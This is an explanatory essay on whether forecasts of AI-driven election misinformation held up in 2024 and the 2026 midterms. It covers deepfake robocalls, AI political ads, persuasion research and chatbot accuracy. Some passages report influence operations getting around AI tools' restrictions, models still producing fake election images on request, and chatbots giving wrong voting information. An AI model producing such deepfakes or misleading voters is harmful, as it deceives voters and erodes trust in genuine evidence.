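The 12%, 6% and under 1% can all be right because they measure different things. In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 election images, of which 1,200, or 12%, are AI-generated. Nearly all of these are jokes, illustrations or campaign art, and only 30 are passed off as real. Fact-checkers find 500 false election posts, including those 30, so AI accounts for 6% of election falsehoods. Over the same period they also debunk 3,500 false posts about health, celebrities and other subjects, so the 30 AI fakes are less than 1% of the 4,000 false posts they have checked.

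## The forecasts of a deepfake election, tested

Warnings about AI in the 2024 election combined four claims: that AI fakes would make up much of the misinformation, that a single fake could swing a vote, that AI would change how people voted, and that it would erode trust in real evidence. The first was wrong. The other three are harder to test, and a catalogue of falsehoods like the News Literacy Project's dashboard is little help in testing them.

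### Who expected what

The most quoted warning came in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum (2024) named false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It noted that almost three billion people were due to take part in elections and linked the danger to generative AI. In another summary of the report, the Forum predicted that the previous year's boom in synthetic content would continue and that many groups would exploit it.

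The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in universities, business, government and civil society, according to IISD, a think tank that works on sustainable development. The experts rated how severe each risk would be, and the category for false information covered every kind, not only AI fakes. The forecast is also hard to score because a severity ranking has no clear point at which it would be wrong.

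PolitiFact reported that experts in the United States had warned of deepfakes showing candidates saying things they never said, and that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Many of those laws required disclaimers on synthetic media close to an election. Experts had also feared large amounts of fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

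The public was worried too. In a Pew Research Center (2024) survey ten weeks before the vote, more than half of Americans were highly concerned that people would use AI to spread fake information about the candidates. In the same survey, 39% expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the campaign and 5% mostly for good ones, while the rest expected an even mix or were unsure.

Americans were worried about AI fakes long before there were many of them. In August 2023, Yan, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (2025) and found that 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation in the coming election. People who had used AI tools were about as worried as those who had not. Those who got their AI news from television had 47% higher odds of being worried. If 80% of other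 people were worried, for example, about 85% of the television group would be. The difference is modest, and Yan and colleagues warn that another factor, such as age, may partly explain it.

### Why some researchers expected less

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted the opposite in 2023, when they argued that the release of Meta's language model LLaMA would not cause a wave of misinformation. They gave their reasons more fully in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

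To mislead voters, someone has to make a false story and then get people to see it. With AI, the first step takes almost no effort, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the second is the real obstacle and that AI does not make it easier. A thousand extra fakes would compete with the existing ones for the same attention.

They also argue from demand that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so a false story spreads mainly among those who agree with its message. These people examine it less critically, and some will share it even if they know it is false. An old video with a new caption is good enough for them, while opponents will reject the story however realistic it looks. Making fakes more realistic therefore has little effect on either group.

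Kapoor and Narayanan say this applies best to polarised, close races in which the main parties can already reach voters equally well. It also applies better to stories about candidates than to lies about voting procedure, because a voter of any political view can believe that polling day has moved.

They also point to earlier false alarms. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2020 election. In 1912, after photo retouching had caused similar fears, a bill in Congress would have made it a crime to edit a person's picture without consent. This history is a reason to be sceptical of new alarms, but it doesn't prove that much better tools will also be harmless.

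Another sceptic, an academic writing in The Conversation, accepted that AI could spread lies on a large scale but found that most of its uses in the campaign up to then were not new (*Americans on alert about possible abuse of AI in election*, 2024).

### AI's share of the misinformation

The sceptics were right about the first claim. AI accounted for 6% of the falsehoods in the dashboard and 4% of European fact-checks in June 2024. Undetected AI is unlikely to change this conclusion. Staff would have had to miss more than 400 AI items, or about seven for every one they tagged, for AI to account for half of the dashboard's 941 entries. They would have had to miss about three for every one they tagged for it to account for even a quarter. Errors on that scale are hard to imagine for pictures and recordings, though nobody can rule them out for text.

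It is less clear that Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the reason. The warnings may have reduced the number of fakes by prompting new laws and making campaigns cautious. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes interviews with 23 technology companies and seven political campaigns. Only a handful of candidates were using AI, partly because internal polls had found voters were nervous about it. Three companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out. But this better explains why campaigns held back than why anonymous accounts did, since those accounts had no reputation to protect.

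### Whether one fake could swing a vote

The best-known American test was the fake Biden robocall. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of the president's voice urged them not to vote in it. Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, had commissioned the recording.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) soon banned robocalls with AI-generated voices and later fined Kramer $6 million. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Chow, writing before the trial, thought the indictment sent "a strong warning" to imitators.

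Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, so the calls did not change the winner. Harvard's Ash Center concluded that they did not appear to make much difference to the vote. The calls may still have kept some people at home. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many voters would believe the president was phoning them personally, but their demand argument applies least well to fakes like these, which gave an instruction about voting in a voice that many Democrats trusted.

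A more worrying case came from Slovakia, where fake recordings circulated shortly before the 2023 parliamentary election. In them, the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer, according to Lawfare. His party lost, but it is unclear whether the recordings contributed.

A fake can also do harm without affecting an election. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, told the BBC that a fake recording of him had inflamed violent clashes around a pro-Palestinian march.

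One fake can swing an election only if the race is close and enough people believe the fake and act on it before anyone corrects it. A few years without a proven case do not rule this out, but no fake in 2024 clearly swung an election, including those that reached millions of people.

### Effects on how people voted

In September 2024, US intelligence agencies judged that generative AI was helping Russia and other foreign actors to "improve and accelerate" their attempts to influence voters. In the assessment, which Chow quotes, they wrote that it did not "revolutionize such operations". One obstacle was getting around the restrictions built into many AI tools. Meta had similarly reported in August that AI had given influence campaigns only "incremental" gains in productivity and content.

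Both assessments are about what propagandists gained from AI. Neither measured what voters did, and both predate the last weeks of the campaign.

Research on persuasion gives some reason to expect small effects. Chow cites studies that found that most political persuasion has very little effect and that voters dislike messages tailored to them personally. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written messages were highly persuasive, sometimes more so than human-written ones. These results may be compatible, because people in an experiment usually read the message they are given, whereas a campaign first has to get their attention.

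Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects that researchers could not see enough of what people shared to judge. Twitter, now X, had ended free access to the interface that researchers used to collect posts in bulk, and Meta had closed CrowdTangle, the tool behind the Instagram study of AI images. Hoffmann also worried about WhatsApp, which is popular with immigrant communities in the United States and encrypts messages so that fact-checkers cannot see them.

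This is a good reason not to treat a lack of visible effects as proof that there were none. Even with full access to posts, a researcher would still have to find out whether the people who saw them voted differently.

AI may also influence votes without deceiving anyone. NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to show the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Golkar also backed the winning presidential candidate, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whose supporters used AI cartoons to make him look likeable. No one has measured how many votes this won, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that cartoons would have cost little without AI. A count of falsehoods would omit the cartoons no matter how well they worked.

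### Trust in real evidence

The experiments on the liar's dividend show that a politician can sometimes gain by calling a true story or a genuine video fake. The forecast was that people would stop believing real evidence in general as fakes became common, which is a broader claim.

Many experts think this has happened or soon will. One told NPR after the 2024 elections that AI had polluted the information ecosystem until people "just started to give up". In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily argued that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake, rather than that AI fakes will fool people.

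These are informed opinions rather than measurements. The surveys by Pew and by Yan and colleagues measured worry about fakes, but people who worry about fakes may just check more carefully. A direct test would be to show similar groups the same kinds of genuine video each year and record how many people believed them. Without such data, the claim is plausible but unproven.

Chatbots cannot yet reliably settle disputes over genuine recordings. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

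### Whether 2024 was too early

Some forecasters replied that the danger had only been delayed. In October 2024, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice told Chow that he was "pretty worried" about 2026 and "definitely 2028", because the models would improve. The 2026 midterms were the first national test of that prediction in the United States.

Political advertisers did adopt AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads "generated or enhanced" with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By October it had found 220, on which advertisers had spent more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). The project called its estimate "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.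 After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the $187 million total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

The ratio is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. If campaigns spent $10 billion on advertising in 2026, AI ads would account for less than 2% of it. The money paid for showing the ads, not for making them with AI, and the total can include ads that AI merely "enhanced" as well as ads with an entirely invented speech.

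Some of the ads were plainly misleading. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attributed the gaps to a patchwork of state laws. Texas, for instance, bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and groups were running AI ads against James Talarico, the state's Democratic Senate candidate, months earlier.

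#### What the ads can test

Growth in AI advertising does not show that AI's share of viral falsehoods grew, because ads reach people through paid placement, while rumours go viral only when people share them. The 2024 dashboard covered only the presidential race, so it would have excluded such ads anyway.

However, the ads test part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Advertisers pay to reach an audience, so if their AI content still persuades few people, a likely reason is low demand rather than limited distribution.

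The results favour the sceptics, but only weakly. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). PolitiFact found that AI ads against him had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June. Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, lost heavily across the country. These results make a decisive effect unlikely, but many things affect an election, and Talarico might have won by more without the ads, so a small effect remains possible. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

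The ads may even have cost their sponsors votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire, and the criticism of Andrew Cuomo's AI ads in New York's 2025 mayoral race, which he lost. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that both left and right distrust AI. She thought Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, would probably have done better to let "the quotes speak for themselves". Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, describes a study in which consumers preferred ads made by people, though that preference may not affect how they vote. However, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that an ad can keep its emotional force even when viewers know it is synthetic.

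#### Falsehoods outside advertising

The evidence on ordinary election falsehoods in 2026 is thinner. The chatbots the Brennan Center tested consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed reported that in further tests in October, AI models would still create fake election images. These tests show what the tools will produce on request. They don't measure what circulated or how many people saw it.

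There are also signs that AI can help distribute misinformation, which would weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. Convincing text gave the operatives an audience they would otherwise have had to build. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, told Xinhua that propagandists can also keep making small changes to a post until some versions get past moderation. Neither example shows that the misinformation changed anyone's mind.

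The midterms passed without a visible AI crisis. *After the Vote*, a review by Open Measures, which monitors harmful online content, concluded that the results raised tensions in political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. However, fewer people may have been able to notice foreign operations. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), sources interviewed before the vote described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

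Chatbots may also give voters wrong information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Most types of answer were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, so a voter who asked 15 such questions would get about one wrong answer. Accuracy was lower in Spanish.

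Only 8% of American adults told Pew that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI summaries in search results reach more people. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, about two in five voters said they had received election details from them. A wrong answer from a chatbot or summary may mislead the voter who reads it without ever becoming a viral rumour that fact-checkers could count.
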